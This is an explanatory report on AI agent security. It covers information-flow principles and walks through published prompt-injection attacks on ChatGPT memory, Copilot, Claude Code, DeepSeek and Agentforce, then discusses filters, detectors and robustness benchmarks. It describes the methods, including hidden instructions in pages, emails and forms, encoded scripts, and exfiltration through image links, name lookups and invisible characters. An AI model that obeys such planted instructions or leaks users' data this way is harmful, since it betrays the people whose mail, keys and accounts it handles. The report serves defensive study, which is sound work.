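Noninterference is stricter than the label check in Microsoft's example. It requires Marco to see the same thing whether or not Priya wrote to Alex. Because she did write, the reply to Marco has to wait for Alex's approval, when the agent could otherwise have answered at once. The label check keeps the sales figures from Marco, but he might infer from the delay that the agent has read something he isn't allowed to see. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive for agents in general.

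Noninterference can also be too strict for simpler systems. Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* give the example of a secret message combined with a random string before an outsider sees it. The output depends on the message, so the system fails the test, even though an outsider who does not know the string learns nothing about the message. A rival definition, nondeducibility, requires only that an observer can never rule out any possible secret input. It accepts this system, but would also accept it if the "random" string were all zeros 99% of the time, when the outsider could nearly always read the message.

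The strength of a noninterference guarantee depends on what the view includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume it contains everything the system tells a user, and they do not try to describe what users learn in other ways. If the view contains the text of messages but not their timing, a system can satisfy the definition and still leak information through timing.

### Authorised exceptions

Joins only make labels more restrictive, so a system with no exceptions would never release anything derived from a secret. Many useful systems have to release some of this information. A login page, for example, reveals a little about the stored password every time it rejects a guess. Rushby gives the example of a device that encrypts network messages, whose output depends on the secret text but has to travel over a public network. The device must also leave the message headers unencrypted, because the network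 needs them to deliver the message.

Declassification is an authorised reduction in the secrecy of data. If Alex decides that Marco may see the sales figures after all, approving the reply adds Marco to its readers. Endorsement is the equivalent for integrity, an authorised increase in the trust placed in data. For example, the user who received the invoice might phone the supplier, confirm the account number and mark it as trusted. The payment tool can then accept it.

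The simplest way to allow exceptions is to exempt certain programs from the policy. Goguen and Meseguer consider such "trusted processes" unnecessarily dangerous, because an exempt program may do anything. They prefer a policy that defines exactly what each exception permits. Rushby's policies do this by specifying the route information must take. Secret text may pass to the encryption device, and the device's output may pass to the network, but the text may not go straight to the network. This breaks Denning's rule that A → B and B → C imply A → C, so Rushby had to modify the definition of noninterference. Specifying the route does not ensure that the device encrypts the text properly, so the device becomes part of the trusted computing base.

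Exceptions also give attackers a new target. If an agent can declassify data, a stranger could persuade it by email to do so. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring that untrusted data not influence the decision to release something. Microsoft has written such a policy for a tool that posts messages to a chat channel. The tool sends the message if the agent has read only trusted data, or if every member of the channel may already read the contents. Otherwise the software prompts the user and lists the people who would gain access.

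The policy treats any release from a trusted context as intentional. This is a reasonable way to exclude prompt injection, but models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. An agent that has read only Alex's instructions and a trusted sales report could still post the figures to the wrong channel, and the policy would allow it.

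## How have deployed agents broken the two principles?

Researchers have repeatedly made commercial agents leak private data or run commands for an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven such attacks, all published in 2024 or 2025, and assesses which established security principles each one violated.

### Eleven attacks, five principles

Complete mediation and secure information flow are two of the paper's five principles. Of the other three, least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its task needs, and TCB tamper resistance means protecting the trusted parts of the system from modification. The fifth, which the paper calls the human weak link, requires a design that accounts for people's mistakes, such as a user approving a request without understanding it, an administrator writing a policy that is too permissive, or a developer leaving a bug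 in the monitor.

The researchers found that secure information flow failed in all eleven attacks. They marked failures of least privilege in six, complete mediation in three, and each of the other two principles in two. Their table does not match their written discussion for three of the attacks.

| Attack | Result | Principles marked besides secure information flow | Difference in the written discussion |
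|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2024) | Private mail leaves in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation | None |
| Devin (coding agent), exposed ports | The agent's files become public | Least privilege | None |
| ChatGPT memory (SpAIware) | Later conversations go to the attacker | TCB tamper resistance | Adds least privilege |
| Amp (coding agent) | The attacker's commands run on the developer's machine | TCB tamper resistance | None |
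| DeepSeek | The attacker takes over the user's account | Complete mediation | None |
| Terminal DiLLMa | The model's output controls the user's terminal | Complete mediation | None |
| ChatGPT Operator (browsing agent) | Personal details go to the attacker's page | Human weak link | Omits human weak link |
| Devin, secret leaks | Secrets leave through several tools | Least privilege | None |
| Cursor (code editor) | Secrets and local files leave | Least privilege | Adds complete mediation and TCB tamper resistance |
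| Claude Code (coding agent) | Secret keys leave in a name lookup | Least privilege | None |
| AI ClickFix | The agent runs commands from a web page | Least privilege, human weak link | None |

### A false memory in ChatGPT

ChatGPT can save facts about a user as "memories" and add them to later conversations. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how a web page could also save a memory. If a user asked ChatGPT to read the page even once, hidden text made the model store a memory that contained further instructions. Every later conversation then included those instructions, which made ChatGPT's Mac app send whatever the user typed, and the replies, to the attacker's server in the web address of an invisible image.

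The attack involved two forbidden flows. Text from an untrusted page entered a store that the model treats as the user's preferences, and private conversations reached an outside server.

Rehberger reported the image route in April 2023, and in December OpenAI added a check for the second flow. The web version of ChatGPT began using an OpenAI service to check whether each link or image was safe to display. But each app had to call the service itself, and the iPhone app did not. The Mac and Android apps, released in 2024, also lacked the check.

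In September 2024, OpenAI released version 1.2024.247 of the Mac app, which stopped it from sending conversations out through images. Web pages could still write memories, so a planted memory could lead the app to give the user false information months later. Rehberger had reported that problem separately in May, but OpenAI had closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. Embrace The Red notes that some information could also still get past the check on links and images.

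### Output that controls a terminal

Programmers often run software in a terminal, a window that displays text and accepts typed commands. Terminals treat certain characters as instructions to change the text colour, move the cursor or copy text to the clipboard. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* shows that a language model's answer can trigger such actions if a program prints it in a terminal without checking for these characters.

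Rehberger wrote a small program that sent a file or web page to GPT-4o and printed the summary. A hostile page could make the model include control characters in its answer, and the terminal acted on them. Some terminals would copy text to the user's clipboard, which could lead to the attacker's commands running. The page could also make Apple's terminal look up a hostname containing text from the model's context, which could leak private data without a click.

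The page was untrusted, and nothing checked the model's answer before it reached the terminal. Anything the model writes after reading an untrusted page should carry the page's low integrity label, but the terminal accepted instructions from the answer. Embrace The Red recommends that programs display control characters as visible text by default, which makes them harmless.

Rehberger demonstrated the attack mainly on his own program, so no vendor had a product to fix. The experiment shows that a program built this way is vulnerable, but it doesn't measure how many deployed programs are.

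### Commands that needed no approval

Anthropic's Claude Code asks the developer to approve many commands before running them, but it has a list of commands it treats as safe and runs without asking. In 2025 that list included a command for testing network connections, which also triggers a name lookup. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how an attacker could use this command to steal data. Hidden instructions in a code file made the agent read secret keys on the developer's machine and put them in the name to be looked up, so the lookup sent the keys to the attacker's server.

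*CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.4, in early June 2025. OSV's advisory *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj*, published that August, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10.

Claude Code had another approval that was too broad. Its tool for reading web pages could fetch anything on Hugging Face's site without asking, although outsiders can publish their own material there. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, this flaw was present from version 0.2.54 until version 2.1.163, so it existed before Anthropic fixed the name lookup and remained long afterwards. Removing one command from the safe list did not affect the web page tool, which had its own list. A rule that the contents of a secrets file may not leave the machine would have covered both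 flaws if the software had enforced it on every outgoing request.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, chats and files. The security group Aim Labs published an attack on it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025, according to the security company Zenity. EchoLeak is separate from the eleven attacks in the table. An outsider sent one email, and Copilot retrieved it later while answering an ordinary question. Instructions in the email then made Copilot send private data to the outsider. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click anything.

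Microsoft had several defences in place, and *EchoLeak*, a case study from George Washington University, describes how the attack got past each of them:

- A classifier trained to recognise injected instructions did not stop the email.
- Software that removed links from Copilot's answers missed one written in a less common format.
- The browser's list of approved image sites let the image request out through a Microsoft service.

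The classifier checked the email's wording, the link remover checked how the link was written, and the browser checked which site it was contacting, but none of them checked what data the request contained. Under Denning's model, the label on Copilot's answer would have carried the restrictions of every private document the answer drew on. A check on the image request would then have blocked it, however the attacker wrote the link. But that check would also have had to cover requests made by the chat window, so information-flow control would still have needed complete mediation.

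The case study recommends separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt, improving the filters on input and output, setting access rules based on where data came from, and tightening the list of approved sites.

### Copilot in 2026

A year after EchoLeak, the security company Varonis published another way to take data from Copilot in *SearchLeak* (2026). The attack began with a link to Microsoft's website. The link contained text that should have served only as a search query, but Copilot also followed it as instructions. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched the employee's mail, calendar and company files and sent some of the results to the attacker. Even an email's subject line could be valuable, because some subject lines contain login codes.

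A Microsoft safeguard displayed any web code in Copilot's answers as plain text, which would have stopped the browser from loading images. But the safeguard ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so the browser had already requested the image. This is the reverse of the timing error in Bishop and Dilger's mail server, which made its check too early. The browser's list of approved sites also failed to stop the request, because it included Microsoft's search engine, whose servers would fetch an image from an address supplied by the attacker.

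The Next Web reported that Microsoft registered the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the fix to early June, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Varonis advises companies to make output safe as it is displayed and to review any approved site that fetches addresses on a user's behalf.

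SearchLeak also shows that labelling only the data an agent retrieves isn't enough, because the attacker's text arrived where the user's own request should have been. A system that marked emails as untrusted and requests as trusted would have given this text the highest integrity label. The system's confidentiality labels could still have stopped the employee's mail from leaving.

On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Copilot, this time zero-click. Each began with an email that the victim never had to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three ways data could leave Copilot as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. A documented block on traffic leaving Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment, failed. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15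 November.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team behind ReLeak had also found EchoLeak and thinks "too little progress has been made". The image route predates both attacks. Zenity traces it to June 2023, when Rehberger demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing.

### Salesforce's sales records

Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, works with companies' customer and sales records. Many companies have a public web form where potential customers enter their details. Each submission becomes a record that an agent may later read, so anyone can send text to the agent without needing an account.

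In 2025 the security company Noma used such a form to make an agent send sales data out in an image request. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, reports that Noma disclosed the flaw, called ForcedLeak, on 28 July and that Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses on 8 September.

The following year Zenity got past that control with a new attack, SalesBleed, described in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). The attack again used the public form, but it sent the data out through name lookups, which the trusted-address control did not block. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, though the agent could have retrieved anything its query tool could reach. Zenity reported the flaw in June 2026, Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August, and Zenity published on 24 September.

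In both years, text from a public form could control what an agent did with confidential records. Salesforce's first fix restricted where links could lead, and its second closed a gap in that restriction. An integrity policy would instead keep the untrusted label on a record from the public form and require approval before the agent used that record to choose which others to retrieve.

### Have real attackers used these flaws?

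Almost all publicly reported cases are demonstrations. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone was exploiting SearchLeak when Varonis disclosed it. The discoverers of ReLeak know of no real attacks either, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Rehberger's posts on SpAIware and Terminal DiLLMa describe only tests, and Poireault mentions no victims of SalesBleed. OpenAI's agents caused real damage when they broke into Hugging Face, but no outside attacker directed them.

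This is only weak evidence that criminals have not used the flaws. A victim of SearchLeak before June 2026 might have noticed little, because Copilot would have worked for a moment and perhaps given an odd answer, and the browser would have contacted only Microsoft's sites.

### What do the labels explain?

Ten of the eleven attacks in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* come from Rehberger's blog, and one of the paper's authors lists the blog as an affiliation, so the person who found most of the attacks also helped to classify them. The paper calls the eleven "representative" but does not explain how they were chosen. Rehberger specialises in prompt injection, and Willison observed in *The Summer of Johann* that each of a series of Rehberger's 2025 disclosures starts by exposing a model to untrusted content. The counts from this collection therefore can't show how common each kind of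 failure is among agents in general.

A case from outside the collection involves a different kind of flaw, which Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for the user to click before starting any of nine built-in tasks. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, it never checked whether the click was real, so another browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's mail. The model didn't have to read any hostile text. The assistant broke Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that the guard reliably identify the source of every request.

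The score of eleven out of eleven for secure information flow also depends on a broad use of the term. The paper defines the principle as preventing sensitive information from leaking. In the attack on Amp, the agent changed its own settings so that the attacker's commands would run, which didn't require leaking a secret. Counting this as a violation makes sense only if the principle also covers integrity. The paper counts one of the Devin cases as a violation on the grounds that the agent accepted instructions from an unknown origin. By that standard, every successful indirect prompt injection breaks secure information flow, so a collection of such attacks is bound to score eleven out of eleven, and the score can't be used to explain how the attacks differ.

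By contrast, the researchers seem to have marked complete mediation too rarely. SpAIware worked because OpenAI's check ran in one app but not in others. This is as clear a failure of complete mediation as any in the collection, but neither the table nor the discussion mentions it. The researchers marked the 2024 Copilot leak partly because the assistant acted without verifying each step with the user, but they didn't mark Operator, which did the same.

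Claude Code is harder to classify. The software checked the command against a rule that wrongly allowed it, which suggests a bad policy. But the command also caused a name lookup, which no check covered. A strict reader could count that lookup as a failure of complete mediation, and exclude DeepSeek from that category because a filter did inspect the file.

The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the relevant tool or let the agent run commands automatically. The paper's discussion cites complete mediation, but a monitor that follows permissive settings is still enforcing its policy. The paper defines the human weak link to include people who make a policy too permissive, yet it does not mark that principle for Cursor. It also reports no test of whether a second group working separately would have assigned the same marks.

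Other classifications fit this kind of attack just as easily. Rehberger (2024) sorted an earlier set of exploits by whether they harmed confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three traditional goals of computer security. Those categories describe the damage, while the five principles identify which safeguard was missing. Both schemes are broad enough to fit almost any attack in hindsight, so a good fit is little evidence that either is useful.

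Each principle leads to a different repair for SpAIware. Complete mediation would require every app to run the check on images. TCB tamper resistance would stop web pages from writing memories, though a page could still steal data from the conversation in which the user opened it. Secure information flow would forbid sending the conversation to an outside server by any route. Separating the principles makes it easy to see that OpenAI's repair addressed the images but left the memories open to tampering.

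There is some evidence that the principles can identify a flaw before anyone exploits it. Rehberger warned in December 2023 that OpenAI had left the check to each app, and the next two apps, for Mac and Android, were then released without it. When Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, it said the problem was not confined to Microsoft. A few months later, The Hacker News (2025) quoted Aim Labs' head, Itay Ravia, describing ForcedLeak as a variant of the same attack. Rehberger's warning was more specific, because it identified a missing check that OpenAI could have added before releasing either app.

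## Why can encoded input pass a filter, and would a better filter or model stop it?

Many agents pass incoming content through an input filter, a rule or classifier that blocks or alters whatever looks dangerous. The filter checks the content as it arrives. If a later component converts the content before acting on it, that component uses something the filter didn't check. In EchoLeak, a link got past Microsoft's link remover this way because it was written in a less common format.

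### The filter and the interpreter

Let x be the input and d the conversion that a later component applies before acting on the data. The filter checks whether x is safe, but security depends on whether d(x) is safe. An attacker therefore needs an x that passes the check and becomes harmful after conversion.

Ordinary software has the same problem with file names. Suppose a server lets visitors read the files in one public folder, and checks that each requested name begins with the name of that folder. A name can also contain shortcuts or steps back to a parent folder, so one that begins correctly may still lead to a private file. Programmers have a standard remedy, which is to convert the name to a standard form, here the full path with every shortcut resolved, before checking it. If c is the conversion to standard form, the rule is:

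y = c(x)

accept only if y is safe

pass on y, never x

The rule works only if d(y) = y, meaning that later components have nothing left to convert. To ensure this, the programmer lists every conversion those components can perform, d₁, …, dₙ, and has c apply them all repeatedly until the text stops changing, in case one encoding is nested inside another. This is feasible for a web server, whose parts are known and whose formats have published specifications, but the list goes out of date when someone adds a component that can read a new format.

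### A decoder with no fixed list

A language model can translate, transcribe, expand abbreviations and apply rules described in plain words. The conversion it performs depends on the user's request and the rest of the context window, so the same file may be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. Nobody can write out the list d₁, …, dₙ for such a component, and the filter runs before the model does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that hostile instructions can also arrive in images, video and audio, which a text filter does not examine.

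A better filter could decode the most common formats before checking. This takes little effort and would catch careless attackers, but a determined attacker needs only one format that the model can decode and the filter cannot. Blocking everything the filter cannot read would also block much legitimate material, such as encryption keys and unusual data files.

Using a second language model as the filter catches more encoded input, because it can do many of the same conversions as the first. The two models may still interpret a text differently, especially if the filter does not have the rest of the conversation. The only general way to find out how a model will interpret a text is to run that model on it, and by then the software can check the model's output instead.

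### The DeepSeek case

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has a chat website where users can upload documents for analysis. Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes a way to take over a user's account there, which Rehberger found in 2024.

Rehberger made the first discovery by asking the chatbot for examples of a certain kind of script. The browser ran one of them instead of displaying it, with no hostile file or encoding involved. This type of flaw, called cross-site scripting, lets someone else's code run inside a web page with the site's privileges.

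To use the flaw against another person, an attacker has to get text to the model during that person's session, which the upload feature made possible. Rehberger prepared a document that contained an encoded script and an instruction to decode it. The model decoded the script and wrote it into its answer, and the browser ran it. The script could then read the user's login token, which was stored in the browser, and anyone with that token could take over the account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the attack as sending the token to an outsider. Rehberger's demonstration only displayed it on the screen, although sending it would have been easy to add. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after Rehberger reported it.

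Embrace The Red explains that the script was encoded because obvious scripts often trigger the firewalls that protect websites, and many models and apps reject them. The encoding was a general precaution, and the post does not show that DeepSeek had such a filter, so the case only illustrates how encoding could defeat one.

Five checks could have interrupted the attack:

| Stage | Form of the script or data | Possible check |
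|---|---|---|
| The user uploads the file | Encoded text | Search for scripts, which works only if the filter can decode them |
| The model reads the file | Encoded text and an instruction | Train the model to ignore instructions in files |
| The answer reaches the browser | Readable script | Display web code as plain text |
| The script reads the login token | Running program | Keep the token where scripts cannot read it |
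| The token leaves | Part of a web request | Limit the sites that the page may contact |

The most important missing check was between the model's output and the browser. The model has finished decoding by then, so the software can examine the exact text the browser will receive. The browser's rules for recognising code are also fixed and public, which restores the condition that the classical rule needs. The software can convert the characters that mark web code into a form that the browser always displays and never runs, so it doesn't have to judge whether a script is hostile.

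This check would have prevented both the attack and Rehberger's original accident, whereas a filter on uploads could have prevented only the attack. DeepSeek fixed the flaw in one day, which suggests that it changed the website and did not retrain the model, though Embrace The Red does not describe the fix. The timing of the check also matters. In SearchLeak, Microsoft's similar safeguard failed because it ran after the browser had received the answer.

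### Copilot and data hidden on its way out

Encoding can also hide private data as it leaves the system. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a 2024 attack that began with an email or shared document containing instructions. When the user asked Copilot about that email or document, the instructions made Copilot search for other messages, including ones with sales figures and login codes. Copilot ran these searches without asking the user.

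Microsoft had already stopped Bing's chat service, Copilot's predecessor, from leaking data through images, so Rehberger used a link. Copilot wrote the stolen text into the link's address in invisible characters. The user saw an ordinary link, and clicking it sent the hidden text to the attacker's server.

In this case the data started as readable text in the mailbox, and the encoding hid it from the user, whose decision to click was the last check. A program that searched Copilot's answers for login codes would also have missed them unless it could decode the hidden characters. Rehberger recommended that Microsoft stop displaying or interpreting those characters. That would block this disguise, but the model could still use others. He also recommended not displaying clickable links and not running tools automatically, neither of which depends on recognising a disguise.

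Rehberger reported the hidden characters to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. On 10 February he demonstrated the complete attack, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. By July the demonstration no longer worked. Microsoft did not explain its fix, but Copilot appeared to have stopped displaying links. Closing the first report was understandable, because invisible characters do little harm alone. They became dangerous in Copilot because it also searched private mail on a stranger's instructions and displayed links to outside sites.

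As with EchoLeak, information-flow labels make decoding unnecessary. A login code keeps its label however Copilot rewrites it, so a check on the label could block the link without finding the code inside it. Similarly, DeepSeek's answer would have carried the uploaded file's low-integrity label, whether or not the script in the file was encoded.

### Which principle failed?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts both cases as failures of complete mediation. It includes the DeepSeek case because the agent processed encoded data meant to get past an input filter. This stretches the classical principle, which concerns access to resources. The user was allowed to upload the file and the model was allowed to read it, so a perfect access check would have allowed both actions. Checking the file for dangerous content is input validation.

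Also, the paper defines complete mediation in terms of requests that an untrusted system sends across the security boundary, and an uploaded file is not such a request. For Terminal DiLLMa, the paper attributes the same mark to poor validation and sanitisation. It seems to use "complete mediation" for both missing checks and checks that give the wrong result.

A better argument for the paper's verdict starts from its view that the model is untrusted. The model's answer is then a request to the browser, either to display text or to run a program. Nothing between the model and the browser distinguished text from programs, so a stranger's program could run unchecked. On this view, complete mediation failed at the output, and would have failed even with a perfect upload filter.

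The browser did apply its own rule when the script requested the login token. The rule lets code on DeepSeek's page read data that DeepSeek's site has stored. The browser was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it had no way to detect that this code had come from a stranger's file.

The argument is weaker for Copilot because the searches stayed within the user's permissions and no rule required approval. A monitor could have checked every search and allowed them all. The failure was in information flow, because private mail was allowed to reach an outside server.

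Unchecked output better explains the DeepSeek case than a weak input filter does, because the flaw appeared before Rehberger had uploaded anything. If so, the repair belongs between the model and the browser. Even if a better filter had blocked the encoded input, the page would still have run any script the model wrote for another reason.

### Rejecting input and checking output

A filter can define what it accepts and reject everything else, rather than look for signs of danger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends this over using heuristics to clean up suspicious input. Cleaning produces new text that may also be dangerous, while rejection leaves nothing for a later component to interpret.

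Explicit criteria work well for narrow fields. A web form can require a phone number to contain only digits and a date to be a real date, which leaves almost no room for instructions, encoded or not. Such criteria work poorly for the body of an email, because any rule that admits normal messages will also admit a polite sentence asking the assistant to forward something. According to the paper, even valid input can carry hostile instructions. Input can also be harmful without containing any instructions, like the invoice with the attacker's account number.

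Converting input to a standard form (normalisation) still helps as a preliminary step. *Multimodal Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested eight commercial models with only their built-in safeguards, using attacks in text, outside content and images. Claude 3 resisted relatively well, but the study concluded that agents still needed defences such as input normalisation. The experiment is evidence that the models were vulnerable at the time, but it does not measure how much normalisation would help, because the models were tested without it.

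Output checks are strongest when the program that receives the output has fixed rules, as a browser or terminal does. But one agent's answers may contain several kinds of formatting and code, and may appear in browsers, terminals and text viewers. Text that is harmless in one may trigger an action in another. The program that displays the answer is usually the best place to convert it to a safe form, because the rules for interpreting the text are built into that program.

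No such conversion will catch a harmful action that is correctly formed. If the mail assistant sends the wrong paragraph to a permitted colleague, the message contains nothing for an output filter to neutralise. Web addresses are also hard to filter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests blocking hidden data in Copilot's links and requiring human approval for access to sensitive data, but warns that nobody can list every safe address, so these measures would give only partial protection.

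### Learned detectors

Developers can also train a classifier to recognise injected instructions. It can generalise beyond a list of forbidden phrases, and adding it doesn't require changing the agent. But a classifier trained on one kind of text may do badly on another. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks against agents built on 19 language models, combining 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios. It found that safety classifiers designed for conversations transferred poorly to instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. The most effective single defence it tested was strengthening the agent's own instructions, though the effect on the agent's usefulness varied between models.

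Detectors also miss some attacks and flag some harmless messages. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it will raise about two false alarms a day for an assistant that reads 200 messages a day. Developers can make the detector less sensitive, but more attacks will then get through.

An attacker who knows about a detector can also target it directly. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, detectors that look for instructions inside data have failed against attackers who adapt to them. Placing a detector in front of a robust model does not necessarily multiply the protection, because an attacker can write one part of a text to fool the detector and another to manipulate the model. If the detector is a language model, it is also exposed to prompt injection. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the internet company found scripts on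 its platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its detection systems.

### The case for a better model

Training the agent's own model to ignore instructions in untrusted data avoids the mismatch between filter and interpreter, which arises because two components read the same text differently. A separate filter can't avoid this mismatch. The trained model can decode a file and then ignore any instructions in it, based on the decoded text and the full conversation, so it doesn't need a list of encodings. It can also resist attacks that use only permitted actions, such as an instruction to write a misleading summary, and training avoids some of the engineering work and lost functions that come with outside controls.

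Measurements from 2026 make this case much stronger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests, with gains in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the card's finding that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included.

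OpenAI has also published a high score. Its GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, compared with 99.99% of direct ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

Results for earlier Claude models show how much the setting and the number of attempts matter. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a test by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat covers the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6.

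| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% across 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, added safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
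| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 0% in 129 scenarios |

The tests differ, so the table cannot show exactly how much the models improved from one row to the next. The exception is the fall from 5.5% to 2.0%, which is a fair comparison because both models were given the same test. The two settings for Opus 4.6 also show that a model can be very robust in one kind of work and weak in another.

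The effect of repeated attempts is more complicated than it may seem. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Opus 4.5, p = 0.047 gives about 38% after ten attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. After 100 attempts the formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives 99%, but the measured figure was 63%. This is probably because scenarios differ in difficulty, so attacks succeed early in the easy ones and most further attempts fail in the rest. A low average can therefore hide a few scenarios in which attacks usually work.

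### How far do the tests reach?

A test can measure a model's resistance only to the attacks it includes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the harder tests, run by Gray Swan. The firm collected 85 records of real agents working on coding and personal tasks. In each record, it chose a place where an outsider could realistically insert text of any length, and gave the attacker a goal that the model could carry out in a single turn. An attacking model called Shade, trained partly on techniques from Gray Swan's public contests, then wrote the injection. The testers replayed the record from that point with the model under test and checked whether it carried out the goal.

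The report gives two reasons for caution in comparing models this way. First, a model may behave oddly when it continues a record that another model began. Second, Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so Shade may be better at attacking Claude than at attacking other models, which would make the others look safer than they are. The one-turn goals also leave out attacks that unfold over a long task.

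Anthropic tests its browser extension with its own attacker, which tries and combines many techniques known to work. This is a demanding test of resistance to known methods, but a new method could do better. Salbego (2026) also uses an adaptive method in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, a study of 14 models.

Broader tests have been less reassuring. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* reports on a public competition designed with British and American government institutes and several leading laboratories. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. *INFUSE* also found that more capable models were not necessarily more robust, and that agents rarely refused an injected instruction openly.

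PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding problems. It says no other known benchmark includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a model that resisted every attack in the other known benchmarks failed when someone tried different ones.

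Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. But attackers look for cases where the model fails rather than choosing at random. Dongol (2026) argues in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences. That study predates the 2026 models and does not prove that they will fail in the same way, but it is a good reason to distrust tests that use only non-adaptive attacks.

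*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model. Its evidence is that attackers have repeatedly defeated the defences of image classifiers and, so far, those of language models. This is evidence of a pattern, but the low rates for Opus 5 suggest that the pattern may be weakening. The paper also argues, independently of this pattern, that developers cannot rely on a model's behaviour as the only barrier because it can vary from run to run or with small changes in the input.

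Researchers also keep finding flaws in deployed products. The United Nations University (UNU) describes CoSnitch as the third major Copilot flaw that Varonis found in 2026, after Reprompt and SearchLeak. A single harmless-looking link could start each attack. Microsoft has since fixed CoSnitch.

A model that never obeyed injected instructions would have stopped Rehberger's uploaded file from attacking a DeepSeek user, but the website would still have been vulnerable. If a programmer had asked for an example script, or asked the model to decode a file, a well-behaved model would have complied and the browser would have run the result.

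## Why are the principles hard to apply to a language model?

Engineers developed complete mediation and secure information flow for ordinary programs, which keep instructions apart from data, run code that someone can read in advance, and do a known job with fixed permissions. None of these assumptions holds for a language model.

### Instructions mixed with data

An operating system can mark each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. This blocks a common older attack, in which an outsider sends a program more data than it has room for and the program runs part of that data. Attackers learned to get around this by reusing code that was already executable, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still treats the protection as a foundation of system security. Parameterised queries similarly separate data from commands in databases.

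Nothing inside a context window enforces a separation between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) attributes this partly to how a model reads text. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an ordinary model has only one embedding per token. The word "send" therefore starts out the same in the user's request and in a stranger's email. Later layers combine each token with its surroundings, including the role marks, so a model can learn to treat the two differently, but nothing forces it to.

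*ASIDE* (2025) changes the first step by applying a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so the same word is represented differently as data than as an instruction. The software must know in advance which text is data, as a mail program does. The rotation makes data easier for the model to distinguish from instructions, but the model must still learn to act on the difference, whereas a processor does not run memory marked as data.

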